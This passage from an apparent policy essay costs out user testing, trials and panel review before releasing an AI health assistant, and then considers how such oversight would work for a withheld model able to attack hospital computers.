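| Design | 300 | 3 |
| Final user test and one repeat | 600 | 2 |
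| Randomised trial | 4,360 | 2 |
| Release decision | The panel | 1 |
| **Total before release** | **5,652** | **14** |

Paying every participant £20 would cost about £113,000, excluding staff costs, so the main objection is likely to be time. The company can do much of the work while the model is being trained, by studying users, writing requirements and trying designs with an older model. That leaves about five months between the finished model and its release.

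Five months is a long time for a company that replaces its models every few months. It could adapt the device regulators' idea of sorting changes by risk. A change that affects neither the answers nor a critical task would need only a written explanation, and a new screen for managing the memory would need the test with 300 people. A new model would need that test and a repeat of the trial in the country with the weakest results, with 1,090 people. This would save time, but the company could miss a fault that appears only in another country.

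The estimate also assumes one language per country, but India's constitution lists 22. A separate trial in each would need almost 24,000 people in India alone, so the company would either launch in a few languages or accept much less evidence for the others. Either choice would disadvantage speakers of the smaller languages.

### A model that can attack computers

Now suppose the same company keeps from the public a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital computers, as OpenAI feared its Astra model might. Most of the steps that worked for the health assistant would become difficult.

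The users who matter most are attackers, who will not agree to be interviewed. A test with 15 people per group would show whether honest programmers understand the warnings, but not whether a skilled criminal can get around the safeguards. To find that out, the company needs experts who try to break them. Staged expansion is also a poor guide to the risk, because a single attacker among the next million users could shut down a hospital. The company could show its evidence to panel members only in confidence, so they could not explain their conclusions to the patients' organisations that nominated them.

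The power to delay has little value when the company is already withholding the model. The people with a complaint may then be the hospital's security staff, who want the model to find the flaws first. The panel cannot help them because it has no power to force a release, and it may not know that the model exists. A better arrangement would be a review every 90 days, at which the company must justify to a small group with access to the evidence why it is still withholding the model and from whom. None of the precedents provides for such a review.

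Human-centred design still has a limited use. Security staff could help design a restricted version for defenders, and they can tell the company how long hospitals take to install a patch. If most need three months, a two-week head start for defenders would achieve little. But a longer head start helps only if no competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, and hospital staff cannot tell the company whether one will.
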